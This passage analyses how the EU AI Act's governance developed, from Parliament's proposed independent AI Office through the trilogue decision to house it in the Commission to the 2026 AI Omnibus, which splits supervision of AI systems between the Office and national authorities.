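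In Parliament's version, a management board would adopt the budget, take strategic decisions, and appoint or dismiss the executive director. Each national supervisory authority would have one vote. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, ENISA and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would each have a seat but no vote. The voting members would elect a chair and two deputies for four-year terms, renewable once, whereas the earlier draft had the Commission chair the board.

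The executive director would run the secretariat and answer to the management board, but could not take instructions from any government or other body. Parliament and the Council could both call the director to report to them. Parliament also barred the national supervisory authorities from taking instructions. Without that rule, a government could have told its authority how to vote on the management board and so influenced the director indirectly.

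An advisory forum would include companies, civil society, trade unions, employers and academics, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. It would meet at least four times a year. Europe's three standardisation organisations would be permanent members, because their technical standards would help determine what companies had to do to comply.

Parliament required only that the office be "adequately funded and staffed". The articles on the office did not set a budget or a number of posts, or provide for fees from companies.

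| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | Advisory board | Advisory board | Independent office |
| Legal personality | No | No | Yes |
| National members | Heads of supervisory authorities | Representatives of member states | Representatives of supervisory authorities |
| Chair | Commission | National representative | Elected from the voting members |
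| Commission's role | Prepares the agenda and must approve the rules of procedure | Attends without a vote | Has a seat without a vote |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Member | Observer | Member without a vote |
| Who investigates companies | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities |
| Who decides on a disputed national ban | Commission | Commission | Commission |

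### Which of its powers were binding?

Article 56b gave Parliament's proposed AI Office 19 tasks, nearly all of which involved advice, coordination or monitoring. The office would issue opinions and recommendations, help authorities share experience, maintain a pool of experts and publish an annual report on how the Act was working. Some tasks overlapped. For example, two separate points required the office to monitor foundation models and hold a regular dialogue with their developers.

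Parliament had added duties for developers of foundation models, its term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The office would monitor how well developers complied, and national authorities could attend its meetings with them. It would also publish guidelines on how much training counted as a "large training run", keep a record of known runs, and report each year on the development and use of foundation models.

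These tasks could have made the office well informed, but they gave it little power over developers. It would record the large training runs it knew about, but Article 56b, unlike the final Act, did not require developers to report them. The office also could not act against a developer that broke the rules. Parliament extended the EU's market surveillance rules to foundation models and made the national supervisory authorities responsible for applying them, so a national authority would have had to enforce them against the developer of ChatGPT.

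National authorities also kept the power to investigate large cross-border cases. Under Article 66a, a national authority would inform the office if it suspected a widespread infringement, or one likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country. The national authority could then ask the other authorities concerned to start a joint investigation, which the office would coordinate. The article ended with the sentence "Investigation powers shall remain within the competence of the national supervisory authorities." The office could arrange for inspectors from several countries to share their findings, but it could not send its own inspectors or start an investigation that no authority had requested.

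Under Article 59a, authorities that disagreed during a case had to cooperate and seek consensus, and the office could mediate. The office would have had less power over these disputes than the European Data Protection Board, which can bind the authority in charge by vote. The Commission would still decide whether a disputed national ban was justified, but Parliament shortened the deadline from nine months to three. For practices that the Act prohibited outright, it would be 60 days.

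Article 67 did give the office a decision to make. It covered AI systems that met all the legal requirements but still posed a serious risk, such as an approved exam-marking program that turned out to disadvantage pupils with disabilities. A national authority would require the company to remove the risk. Under paragraph 4, the office would then decide whether that measure was justified and could propose others. But paragraph 5 told the Commission to communicate "its decision" to the authorities and companies concerned. The Commission had been the decision-maker in its own original text, and Parliament seems to have changed paragraph 4 without fully adapting paragraph 5. The text was therefore unclear about the office's most significant power, which even on the broadest reading applied only to a measure that a national authority had already taken.

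The office's powers were closer to ENISA's than to those of the anti-money-laundering authority. The negotiators could have strengthened the office later, but Parliament's text would not have created a European regulator for AI companies.

### The case for an office

Tudorache argued that no member state could properly deal with the largest technology companies alone. National authorities need specialists who can question a developer's account of its own model, and a small country may have none. With a pool of experts, an authority in Malta or Latvia could have asked for help instead of recruiting a full team. But the argument supports a stronger body than the one Parliament adopted, because the national authority would still have had to run the investigation under its own name and defend its decision in court.

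Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads a cross-border case. Many large technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so people throughout the EU depend on the Irish authority's speed and resources. For AI, Parliament instead wanted the authority in the country where the infringement took place to lead, wherever the company had its offices.

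This would have prevented companies from choosing their lead regulator by where they put their headquarters. It works well for a faulty recruitment program at a single employer, but a chatbot may break the same rule in all 27 countries on the same day, and Article 59a did not specify which authority would then take the lead. The binding decision in the November draft would have solved this problem. Without it, a dispute between authorities could have delayed a case before anyone had examined the product.

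Waem and Demircan, who both worked at the law firm DLA Piper, compare data protection with competition law, where the Commission handles the main cross-border cases itself. They argue that member states find it harder to enforce rules in more complex fields. They favour more centralised enforcement than under the GDPR, mainly because it would give businesses more legal certainty, and warn that fragmented enforcement could drive away investors and developers.

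Small technology companies had their own reasons for wanting an agency. DIGITAL SME, which represents them, had already called for a broader mandate for the board in an open letter signed by 60 companies and business associations. It feared that the cost of complying with the Act would weaken European firms and leave the EU dependent on AI from elsewhere. An agency could measure these effects as well as monitor compliance. The association pointed out that the EU had created new bodies for new technologies before, such as the European Atomic Energy Community and ENISA. But the atomic energy community can inspect nuclear sites while ENISA mainly gives advice, so these examples don't show how much power an AI body needs.

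### The objections

Competition Policy International reports that conservative members of Parliament had resisted an AI agency for budgetary reasons, although policymakers broadly agreed that enforcement needed some central elements. Its *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* adds that member states had resisted too. The Council's general approach shows that the governments wanted to run the coordinating body themselves, and it did not provide for a separate institution.

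Axel Voss had tried to delete the call for an agency in 2020, but he supported European coordination. His *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022) called for an "adequately resourced AI board" that would include the national authorities, the European Data Protection Board and ENISA. Such a board could use its members' existing staff and would not need a director or a budget department.

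The objection about cost was stronger against Parliament's adopted text than against an agency in general. Member states would have paid for 27 national authorities with full investigative powers, and the EU would have paid for an office that could not replace any of them. A stronger office might have justified its cost by taking over the hardest cases, but it would also have taken more power from the governments whose approval it needed.

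A board still needed staff to prepare its work, and in both the Commission's and the Council's versions, the Commission provided them. National representatives who met a few times a year could discuss foundation models, but they could not follow new releases from week to week or build the tools to test them. For the EU to keep up with these models under a board, the Commission would have needed more specialists.

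## Why did negotiators place the AI Office inside the Commission?

In their opening positions, all three institutions wanted national authorities to enforce every rule against companies, but they disagreed over who would coordinate those authorities. By December 2023, negotiators had agreed to an arrangement none of the institutions had asked for, in which the Commission alone would enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models through an AI Office inside one of its departments. They negotiated the model rules and the governance rules together, and the model rules explain much of the change.

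### A few companies instead of thousands

National governments take turns presiding over the Council for six months each, and the presidency negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all of them. Spain held it in the second half of 2023. On the eve of the trilogue of 24 October, Dragoș Tudorache named foundation models and governance as two of the three main remaining obstacles. Fleming-Jones reports in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that Tudorache saw no scenario in which the duties Parliament wanted for these models would disappear from the Act. Negotiators still had to settle which models the duties would cover.

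The negotiators moved towards two tiers of duties, the stricter one for the most powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023), this meant that Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. The stricter duties would mainly affect the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. In the version that Waem and Demircan describe, these duties resembled the final Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

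Supervising such providers is different from supervising AI systems. Thousands of companies sell AI systems, often to local customers, and an authority in Lisbon is well placed to inspect a recruitment program that a Portuguese employer uses. But a frontier model is the same product in every member state. If every national authority had to check it, 27 teams would test the same model and question the same company, and many would lack the engineers to do it. If one national authority led for all the others, the EU would risk repeating its experience with data protection, where enforcement depends heavily on Ireland's regulator.

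In November, Parliament's negotiator Tudorache said, "You can't have enforcement just at the national level," pointing to large platforms in particular, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament's June text had left enforcement against model developers to national authorities, so he seems to have come to favor more centralized enforcement than that text provided.

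### The presidency's first sketch

The Spanish presidency outlined a solution in note 13921/23 of 17 October, which it sent to the governments' ambassadors a week before the trilogue. The presidency had no draft articles yet, only "landing zones" on which it wanted early reactions. It treated foundation models and governance as a single topic. It proposed an AI Office that would discuss serious risks with the providers of very capable models, collect complaints and alerts, and work with open-source developers. The Office would also keep a register of "vetted red-testers", outside experts whom providers could hire to look for dangerous weaknesses in their models. National authorities would continue to supervise AI systems, with the AI Board still coordinating them.

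The presidency wanted the Commission to host the Office "administratively" but to present it as a "self-standing organisation", partly by giving it its own website. It cited the example of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a part of the Commission that helps enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The presidency argued that the Office could share the centre's expertise and use the EU's supercomputers, and that a new entity would cost more to set up. It also suggested that a levy on providers of the most capable models could pay for extra staff, but the final Act does not include one.

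A body can look self-standing without being independent. A website helps the public find out whom to contact, but it does not protect an official from a superior who wants a different result. In its paragraphs on hosting, the presidency did not mention who would appoint the head of the Office or who could give that person orders.

The Office's remit was also undecided. Elsewhere in the note, the presidency considered requiring governments to report on police use of live facial recognition, perhaps twice a year, to either the Office or another EU body. The Office would have helped the Commission spot abuses, giving the Office a role in a sensitive area of national policing, well outside the supervision of model providers.

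### Von der Leyen's call for a global role

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed the idea on 2 November at the AI Safety Summit in England. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* (2023), she called for a European AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models and enforce common rules for them in all 27 member states. She said the Office should have a "global vocation" and cooperate with similar bodies, including the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom and the United States had just announced.

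Von der Leyen wanted the Office to follow four principles. Independent scientists should have the money and computers to evaluate AI systems, countries should accept common procedures for testing, companies should report every significant incident, and trusted outsiders should be able to raise alerts. In her speech, she described the scientists' independence as essential but did not specify where the Office should sit or whether it should be independent of the Commission.

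### The talks nearly fail

On 7 November the presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to enforce certain duties for foundation models. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, explains that the Commission could open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand access to a model, order the provider to comply and impose sanctions.

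Within days, the rules for foundation models were themselves in doubt. France and Germany wanted to withdraw the planned approach, fearing it would harm European developers such as France's Mistral. Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that on that day he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most. Italy joined the opposition, as Mangin reported in *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The three governments wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of the presidency's tiers, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023).

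If they had succeeded, a central enforcer would have had few binding rules to enforce. On 15 November Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, mentioned another option, which was to leave the model rules out of the Act and entrust them to the future AI body and to implementing acts. But Mangin quotes him as adding that "delegating is not the desired scenario". Under this option, the body would have helped to write the rules as well as apply them. An agency could hardly have done this, given the limits that *Meroni* places on delegated discretion, so this option would also have favoured the Commission.

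The Office's location attracted much less attention than the model rules. Tudorache called governance "less heated" than the other open issues. By 6 December, when the last trilogue began, Eunews no longer listed it among the subjects that needed intensive mediation.

It was still somewhat unclear what the Office would do. IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), a short news item, describes a compromise that MEPs discussed on 21 November, in which the AI Office would oversee enforcement but member states would carry out its tasks. This was closer to Parliament's original plan than to the presidency's proposal of two weeks earlier.

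### The reasons in note 16097/23

The presidency explained its choice most fully in note 16097/23 of 28 November 2023, in which it asked the ambassadors for a new negotiating mandate. It argued that if the governments accepted the new rules for general-purpose AI models, "a new approach to the governance would be required", because these rules needed more centralised oversight and enforcement.

The presidency also wanted to preserve what it called "well-functioning" national market surveillance. National authorities had long checked products such as toys and machinery but had not yet enforced the AI Act, so the presidency was predicting that they would do this well too. The AI Board would gain tasks, including giving the Commission opinions on alerts about models. The presidency expected the Office to become an "international reference point", since no other body had the power to enforce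 rules on general-purpose models.

The note covers the Office's location in one sentence, which states that the Commission would host it because this "would ensure the most effective use of resources". Of the four reasons, only this one favours the Commission over an agency, which could also have centralised oversight of models, left AI systems to national authorities and become an international reference point. The presidency neither compared the two forms nor discussed whether the Office should be independent.

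The draft articles attached to the note were less settled than the argument. In many places they named the enforcer as "[Commission/AI Office]", in the square brackets that negotiators use for undecided wording. This enforcer could demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to withdraw it from the market. The articles gave the power to impose fines to the Commission alone, without brackets. They were also not fully consistent. One allowed "a decision of the AI Office" to classify a model as having systemic risk, while the next gave the same power to the Commission.

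The brackets probably mean that the negotiators were still choosing a name for the enforcer, having already decided to give the powers to the Commission. The first article on enforcement gave the Commission "exclusive powers" over the model rules and required it to entrust the work to the bracketed body, without limiting the Commission's freedom to organise itself. It is therefore unlikely that the negotiators would still have given the Office powers of its own, although the brackets alone suggest they might have.

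The draft also referred to a Commission decision that "has established" the Office, but it left the decision's date blank, and no such decision existed yet. By 28 November at the latest, negotiators therefore expected the Commission to create the Office by its own act and the AI Act only to refer to it.

Each institution could find part of its position in the draft. According to notes in the text, the articles on the AI Board came from the Council's general approach and those on the advisory forum from Parliament's proposal. Parliament also kept the name "AI Office". The Commission received the largest new role, although in 2021 it had not asked for enforcement powers over models.

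That role initially covered few companies at its strictest level. The draft set the computing threshold for high-impact capabilities at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the final Act, and hardly any model at the time had used that much. It added a separate presumption for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

### From the deal to the Commission's decision

When the negotiators met on 6 December, they dealt with model rules and governance first. They took more than 22 hours to agree on the model rules, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*, and they placed the Office within the Commission. When the whole deal was complete two days later, the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, announced in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the Office would be "in my services". The Commission's press release,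 which the Flemish government agency VLAIO republished as *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, repeated the presidency's phrase "international reference point".

In January, officials had not yet decided how much autonomy the Office would have. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* summarises a draft decision that the news outlet Euractiv obtained. The Office would have a separate budget line, but officials were still discussing whether it would set its own political objectives or simply extend the Commission's existing AI unit.

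The Commission adopted the decision on 24 January 2024. Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future ‘European Artificial Intelligence Office’* reported that Parliament and the Council were still examining the December agreement at the time. An agency would have had to wait for its founding law. In the decision, the Commission said it was acting early because preparation for the AI Act had to start as soon as possible, and it reserved the right to revise the decision once the Act was law.

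The decision placed the Office under the Commission's ordinary hierarchy rather than making it autonomous. The Office may investigate possible breaches and carry out evaluations, but it only assists in preparing the Commission's decisions. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category for administrative structures whose tasks span departments or institutions. The decision includes von der Leyen's phrase "global vocation" but not the presidency's "self-standing organisation".

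France offered to host the Office soon after the ambassadors unanimously approved the political agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Member States give green light to political agreement with European Parliament*. The Commission did not need to hold a competition to choose a location, since the department that houses the Office already had premises. The French offer suggests that creating an agency would have started a competition to host it.

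Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 148*, the final text resolves the problem of the brackets by defining the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the Act and supervise AI. It therefore no longer made any legal difference whether an article named the Office or the Commission.

### Which reasons are documented?

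The two presidency notes cite the use of existing resources and the cost of a new entity as reasons for placing the Office inside the Commission. The Commission's decision cites urgency, but as a reason for acting before the AI Act was in force, not for rejecting an agency. Other explanations are plausible but rest on inference.

Lack of time is the best supported of these explanations. The negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024, and even after talks resumed in November, Zenner told the IAPP that the chance of doing so was about 50%. No institution had proposed an agency that could enforce rules against model providers, so the negotiators would have had to write its founding provisions within weeks, including rules on its boards, director, seat and appeals against its decisions. Legislators needed almost three years for the anti-money-laundering authority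 (AMLA), even though they started from a complete Commission proposal.

The earlier resistance that Competition Policy International reported is also good evidence that governments disliked the idea of an agency. Under the presidency's plan, governments did not have to approve another institution, and they kept both the AI Board and the supervision of AI systems. They accepted more power for the Commission over models, but that power affected few companies based in their countries. France and Germany objected to the content of the model rules rather than to who enforced them.

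Negotiators may have placed the office inside the Commission partly to avoid a legal challenge under *Meroni*, which limits the delegation of powers. But neither presidency note mentions those limits, and Parliament and the Council were about to approve wide supervisory powers for AMLA, which gave negotiators a recent model for dealing with the risk.

The Commission also had an interest in the result. It took part in the trilogues, and its president and the responsible commissioner publicly supported the Office. But the Council presidency wrote only that the October ideas came from the "technical level", so it is unclear who first suggested hosting the Office in the Commission.

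### Did the negotiators trade independence for power?

One reading of these events is that the final Act created a powerful office with little of the independence Parliament had proposed, though Parliament's version would have had few binding powers.

| | Parliament's proposed AI Office, June 2023 | Presidency's draft, November 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent EU body with legal personality | Office hosted by the Commission | Function of the Commission, without legal personality |
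| Who directs it | Executive director, who answers to a board of national authorities | Commission | Commission |
| Who may not take instructions | The executive director and national authorities | Members of the scientific panel | Members of the scientific panel |
| Main task | Coordinate national authorities and monitor model developers | Supervise model providers | Supervise model providers |
| Who enforces the model rules | National authorities | Commission, exclusively | Commission, exclusively |
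| Who can order the withdrawal of a model | National authorities | "[Commission/AI Office]" | Commission |
| Who coordinates national authorities | The office itself | AI Board, with support from the Office | AI Board, with support from the AI Office |

The first half of the reading is accurate, but while Parliament's office would have been independent of the Commission, it would not have been independent of the national authorities. Through the management board, they could have restrained an executive director who criticised their slow enforcement.

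The Commission legally holds the powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so "strong powers" describes the Commission better than the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) writes that the Office has "sole authority" to enforce these rules. In practice the Office's staff do that work, but they use the Commission's powers.

The Office shares the Commission's independence from governments, so "little independence" is also too broad. A French minister, for example, is not allowed to order it to spare Mistral. The gap in the Act is that it does not protect the officials who evaluate models from superiors within the Commission who also want to promote AI in Europe. The independent scientific panel partly compensates for this, but the Commission selects its members and decides what to do about their alerts.

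The negotiators moved the powers over model providers from national authorities to the Commission, then gave the staff who would use them the name of the office Parliament had proposed. The documents do not show that they deliberately traded that office's independence for powers. An agency could have had both, as AMLA does, but no such agency was under consideration.

### The argument over the Office's autonomy

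Novelli and colleagues criticise the result for limiting the Office's autonomy. The Office lacks legal personality, its department's management plan guides its priorities and how it distributes its resources, and it must avoid duplicating the work of other EU bodies and national authorities. Neither the Act nor the Commission's decision sets out how to resolve conflicts when their work overlaps. In the paper's example, a company develops a healthcare system that uses patients' data, and the AI Office might stress the benefits of the innovation while the European Data Protection Board insists on strict privacy rules.

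According to the paper, outsiders will probably also struggle to see how the Office reaches its conclusions. The Commission can refuse access to documents if disclosing them would harm a company's commercial interests, and much of what model providers submit could fall under that exception. The Office's advice to the Commission may also stay internal. A company or civil society group that challenges a decision in court would then have trouble finding out why the Commission made it. The paper therefore recommends interpreting the exceptions narrowly and keeping better records of what the Office contributed.

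The paper suggests a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like the EU's food safety and medicines agencies, as a "potentially more effective" alternative. The agency would have a defined mission, more distance from the Commission's political agenda and the authority to issue binding decisions. But the paper warns that it could become isolated, conflict with the Commission's strategy, or reduce its workload by declaring that only "pure AI" fell within its remit, leaving out products in which AI is one component among several. As remedies, the paper proposes regular evaluations and units inside the Commission that duplicate some of the agency's work, though these units would add to the cost.

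One advantage of placing the AI Office inside the Commission was speed, which matters in a field where companies release new models every few months. The Office existed by February 2024 and could begin preparing the first guidance and codes of practice before the Act entered into force. If an AI agency had needed as long as AMLA to start work, it would have begun supervision in early 2028, roughly 18 months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. But legislators could have kept this advantage and still created an agency by letting the Commission enforce the rules at first and transferring the work later.

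The cost argument is weaker. Placing the office inside the Commission saves the expense of a management board, a separate personnel department and new premises. But the largest expense is the engineers and lawyers who examine the models, and any EU body would have had to recruit them.

The most persuasive reply is the Commission's experience. Roberto Viola, who heads the department that contains the Office, said in February 2024 that it would work alongside the teams for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest digital platforms. Those teams had "plenty of experts in algorithms", according to ERA Portal Austria (2024). But the Commission had supervised large platforms under the DSA for only a few months, and it opened its first formal case after the negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Its decades of competition cases against large companies are better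 evidence that it can collect documents, hear a company's defence and justify a fine in court, though they show less about whether it can test a frontier model.

Viola also defended the Office's double task of supervising AI and supporting innovation, saying that one must always look at "the two sides of the coin". Officials who know how companies build and use models may write more workable rules. But the two tasks can conflict in particular cases, such as when the Office finds a serious risk in a model on which many European start-ups depend. The same department then has to weigh a restriction against its own goal of spreading AI, and outsiders may doubt its decision even if the officials acted properly.

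An agency would reduce this conflict but might not remove it, because agencies usually keep ties to their parent departments. Some of Novelli and colleagues' proposals would not require a new institution. The Commission could publish guidelines on which decisions the Office may take itself, how financially independent it is and how it chooses outside experts. The legislators could also forbid anyone to instruct the Office's staff on an evaluation's technical findings, while leaving the decision on a fine to the commissioners. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, they extended the Office's supervision to some AI systems but did not add such a rule.

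## Which AI systems does the AI Office supervise, and which stay with national authorities?

The 2024 AI Act made the Commission, through the AI Office, the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models and left most AI systems to national market surveillance authorities. In 2026 the AI Omnibus also gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems, such as ChatGPT, that companies build on their own models, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines.

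### How the 2024 Act divided the work

Article 74 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance to AI systems. An authority that already inspects toys or radio equipment can therefore use familiar powers, such as demanding documents or ordering a company to withdraw a product.

Each country chooses its own authorities, within limits. As in the 2021 proposal, financial supervisors normally check the high-risk systems of banks and insurers. For policing, border control and the courts, the final Act requires countries to choose the data protection authority or a body that meets the same standards of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks the systems that EU institutions use.

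From the start, the AI Office had powers over some AI systems as well as models. If a company built a chatbot on its own model, the 2024 Act gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot too. But the Act did not explicitly remove national authorities' powers, so OpenAI could in theory have faced questions about the same feature of ChatGPT from the AI Office and from authorities in 27 countries.

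The Act also gives national authorities a way to get information about models they do not supervise. Suppose an authority is investigating a high-risk recruitment program, and the developer of the underlying model refuses to explain how the model works. The authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The 2026 amendment kept this rule, which matters most for small countries because they have little leverage over an American model developer.

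### The AI Board since 2024

The final Act kept most of the Council's 2022 design for the AI Board, including one representative per member state. In its rules of procedure, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) describes itself as an "independent advisory group". The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers, who may speak but not vote.

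The Board tries to reach consensus. If a member asks for a vote, each country has one vote, and a simple majority of members (14 of 27) can adopt an opinion. In a written vote, a country that misses the deadline counts as agreeing. Changing the rules of procedure requires a two-thirds majority (18 countries).

The AI Office has more influence over the Board than its lack of a vote suggests. Under the 2024 rules, it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda with the chair, writes the minutes and chairs all the sub-groups, although sub-group members may elect a co-chair. Documents can arrive as little as seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases, so a representative from a small ministry may have little time to form a separate view of a technical paper that the Office's specialists have worked on for months.

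Besides coordinating the national authorities, the Board advises on guidelines and draft implementing rules and discusses wider AI policy. According to the European Commission, it met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. With the Commission, it confirmed that two codes of practice, one for general-purpose models and one for labelling AI-generated content, were adequate ways for companies to show compliance. It has also endorsed a paper on how the Act fits with the EU's medical device laws and several reports on technical standards. These documents mostly help companies and authorities understand the rules. Unlike the European Data Protection Board, the Board cannot settle a dispute between two authorities by a binding vote.

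A standing sub-group of market surveillance authorities handles much of the practical coordination. It also serves as the cooperation group that EU product law requires for each type of product, and in that role it can adopt its own recommendations. Inspectors can use it to compare cases, for example when the same recruitment program is sold in several countries.

The Board's chair initially rotated every six months, from Hungary to Poland and then Denmark. The 2024 rules required the Board to settle on a permanent method for choosing its chair by 1 January 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that members might elect a chair as early as December 2025, but the reform took almost a year longer. The Board endorsed the two-year elected term on 18 November 2026 and expects to first use the new rules in early March 2027, according to the European Commission's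 *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Ireland, which held the Council presidency, chaired the November meeting.

There are four meetings a year, so a chair who served for six months led about two. An elected chair should lead about eight, which is enough to follow a set of guidelines from first draft to adoption and to gain some experience to draw on when challenging the Office's agenda.

### The AI Omnibus reopens the question

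The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would also make the AI Office exclusively responsible for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and for systems in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervised under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

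The negotiators had little time, because without an amendment the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. Companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The delay in setting up national authorities was another reason for postponing the rules, according to Council note 6245/26 of 12 February 2026. Some governments were therefore negotiating over the AI Office's powers before they had appointed the authorities that would otherwise supervise AI systems.

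Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, wrote two compromise texts in quick succession. The first required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected that a company had broken the rules. The second, dated 12 February, allowed but did not require it to open an investigation, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported. The second text also gave more detail on the Office's powers to request information and inspect premises.

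Discretion is useful because a small team that must investigate every reasonable suspicion may spend its time on minor cases. National competition authorities and the Commission's competition department also choose their priorities. But the change mattered more here than in competition law, because the same proposal stopped national authorities from acting in the Office's place.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects written comments from 21 governments on the second compromise. The Council's position, which ambassadors agreed on 13 March, kept the Office's exclusive responsibility and gave the Office a list of specific powers, plus any others that a national market surveillance authority had. During the negotiations with Parliament, the presidency simplified this approach so that the Office would have the same powers as a national authority. In Council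 note 8260/26 of 17 April, the presidency wrote that the Office "steps into the shoes" of such an authority. The new articles would specify and limit the Office's powers, much as a national law would.

Parliament adopted its position in late March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It accepted that the Office should supervise AI on very large platforms. But according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it wanted the country where the platform had its main establishment or legal representative to be able to act if the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement. The DSA contains a similar rule.

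This would have given Ireland an important role, which Parliament had tried to avoid in 2023. In 2026, Parliament seems to have preferred a possible Irish investigation to none.

By mid-April, Parliament and the Council differed on the Office's role only over whether its supervision should be exclusive, according to the presidency's note. The presidency asked governments whether they could accept Parliament's approach for systems built on a model from the same provider. It warned that if they did, negotiators would have to clarify how national action related to the Office's.

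The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Office kept its exclusive responsibility, but national authorities gained the right to ask it to assess a suspected infringement. The Office must reply within four months, stating whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. It must take "utmost account" of the request, but it does not have to agree.

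The final text shows signs of haste. Two provisions allow a national authority to ask the Office to look into a case. Article 75(2a) requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion and sets the four-month deadline, while Article 75a(2) requires only a "reason to suspect" and sets no deadline. Article 75(2a) also refers to paragraph 1a for the rules on mutual assistance, although they are in paragraph 1b. These slips are unlikely to decide a case, but an authority with only modest evidence can't be sure when it will get an answer.

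### What Article 75 now covers

The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the AI Office exclusive authority over two groups of AI systems. One consists of systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both. A company therefore cannot avoid the Office's supervision by developing the model in one subsidiary and a chatbot built on it in another.

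The other group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the DSA, which sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A system can belong to this group regardless of who developed its underlying model, and even if it doesn't use a general-purpose model.

For systems built on the same provider's or group's model, the legislators kept four exceptions, under which national authorities remain responsible:

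| Exception | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated products | AI systems related to products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices | A talking toy that uses its maker's own model |
| Critical infrastructure | High-risk systems in point 2 of Annex III, such as safety components for road traffic or for water, gas and electricity supply | A system that keeps pressure in a gas network within safe limits |
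| Police, border and financial bodies | Systems that these bodies provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)" | A loan-scoring tool that a banking group builds on its own model |
| Courts | High-risk systems in point 8 of Annex III that concern the administration of justice | A program that helps judges research and interpret the law |

The exception for the courts covers only part of point 8. Point 8 also covers systems designed to influence how people vote, which the AI Office supervises if the same company developed both the model and the system. None of the four exceptions applies to AI systems on very large platforms.

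The Office's exclusive responsibility also depends on a company's role. It covers providers, but it covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. A hospital or employer that uses ChatGPT therefore answers to a national authority for that use.

National authorities still take part in the Office's cases. They must help with inspections in their territory, and the Office must notify them before it restricts or withdraws a system on their market. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must help. The provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the Office, which informs the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

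Some high-risk systems must pass an outside assessment before they go on sale. When the Office supervises such a system, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but delegates it, at the provider's expense, to the same private certifiers that other companies use.

The high-risk rules will apply to most uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, the Office's work on AI systems mainly concerns the banned practices and the transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images so that software can detect them.

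### ChatGPT, a bank and a police force

OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office alone supervises OpenAI's compliance with its duties for the chatbot. If ChatGPT failed to make clear that users were talking to a machine, a national authority could send the Office a request but could not open its own case against OpenAI. A company that used ChatGPT to rank job applicants would be a deployer and remain under national supervision.

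If a start-up builds a rival chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises it, even though it might behave almost identically to OpenAI's own chatbot and pose the same risks. If OpenAI then bought the start-up, the AI Office would supervise the same, unchanged chatbot. Supervision therefore depends on company ownership, which is easier to establish than risk but is sometimes a poor guide to it.

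Suppose a bank uses another company's model to build a tool that decides who qualifies for a loan. Credit scoring is a high-risk use. Because the bank and the model's developer are separate companies, the tool falls outside the AI Office's exclusive responsibility even without the exception for financial institutions. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor normally checks the tool. That supervisor knows how the bank lends but may know little about language models. If it found that the tool rejected applicants from certain districts, it could examine the bank's data and instructions itself, but it might need the AI Office's help to find out whether the underlying model caused the problem.

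The exception for financial institutions matters if a banking group trains its own general-purpose model and builds the scoring tool on it, because the AI Office would otherwise supervise the tool instead of the financial supervisor.

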